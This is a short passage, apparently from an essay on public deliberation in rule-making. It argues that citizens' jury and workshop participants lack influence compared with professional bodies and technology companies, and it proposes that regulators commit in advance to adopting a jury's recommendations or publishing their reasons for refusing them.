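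The most serious objection is that participants usually have no power. They go home after the last session, while professional bodies and technology companies keep meeting officials as those officials work out the details. The government responded to the Commission's 44 recommendations, but the 78 workshop participants had made none of their own. Before a jury meets, a regulator could promise to adopt each of the jury's recommendations or publish its reasons for refusing. The regulator should probably keep the final decision, because it will still have to answer for the rule years later.
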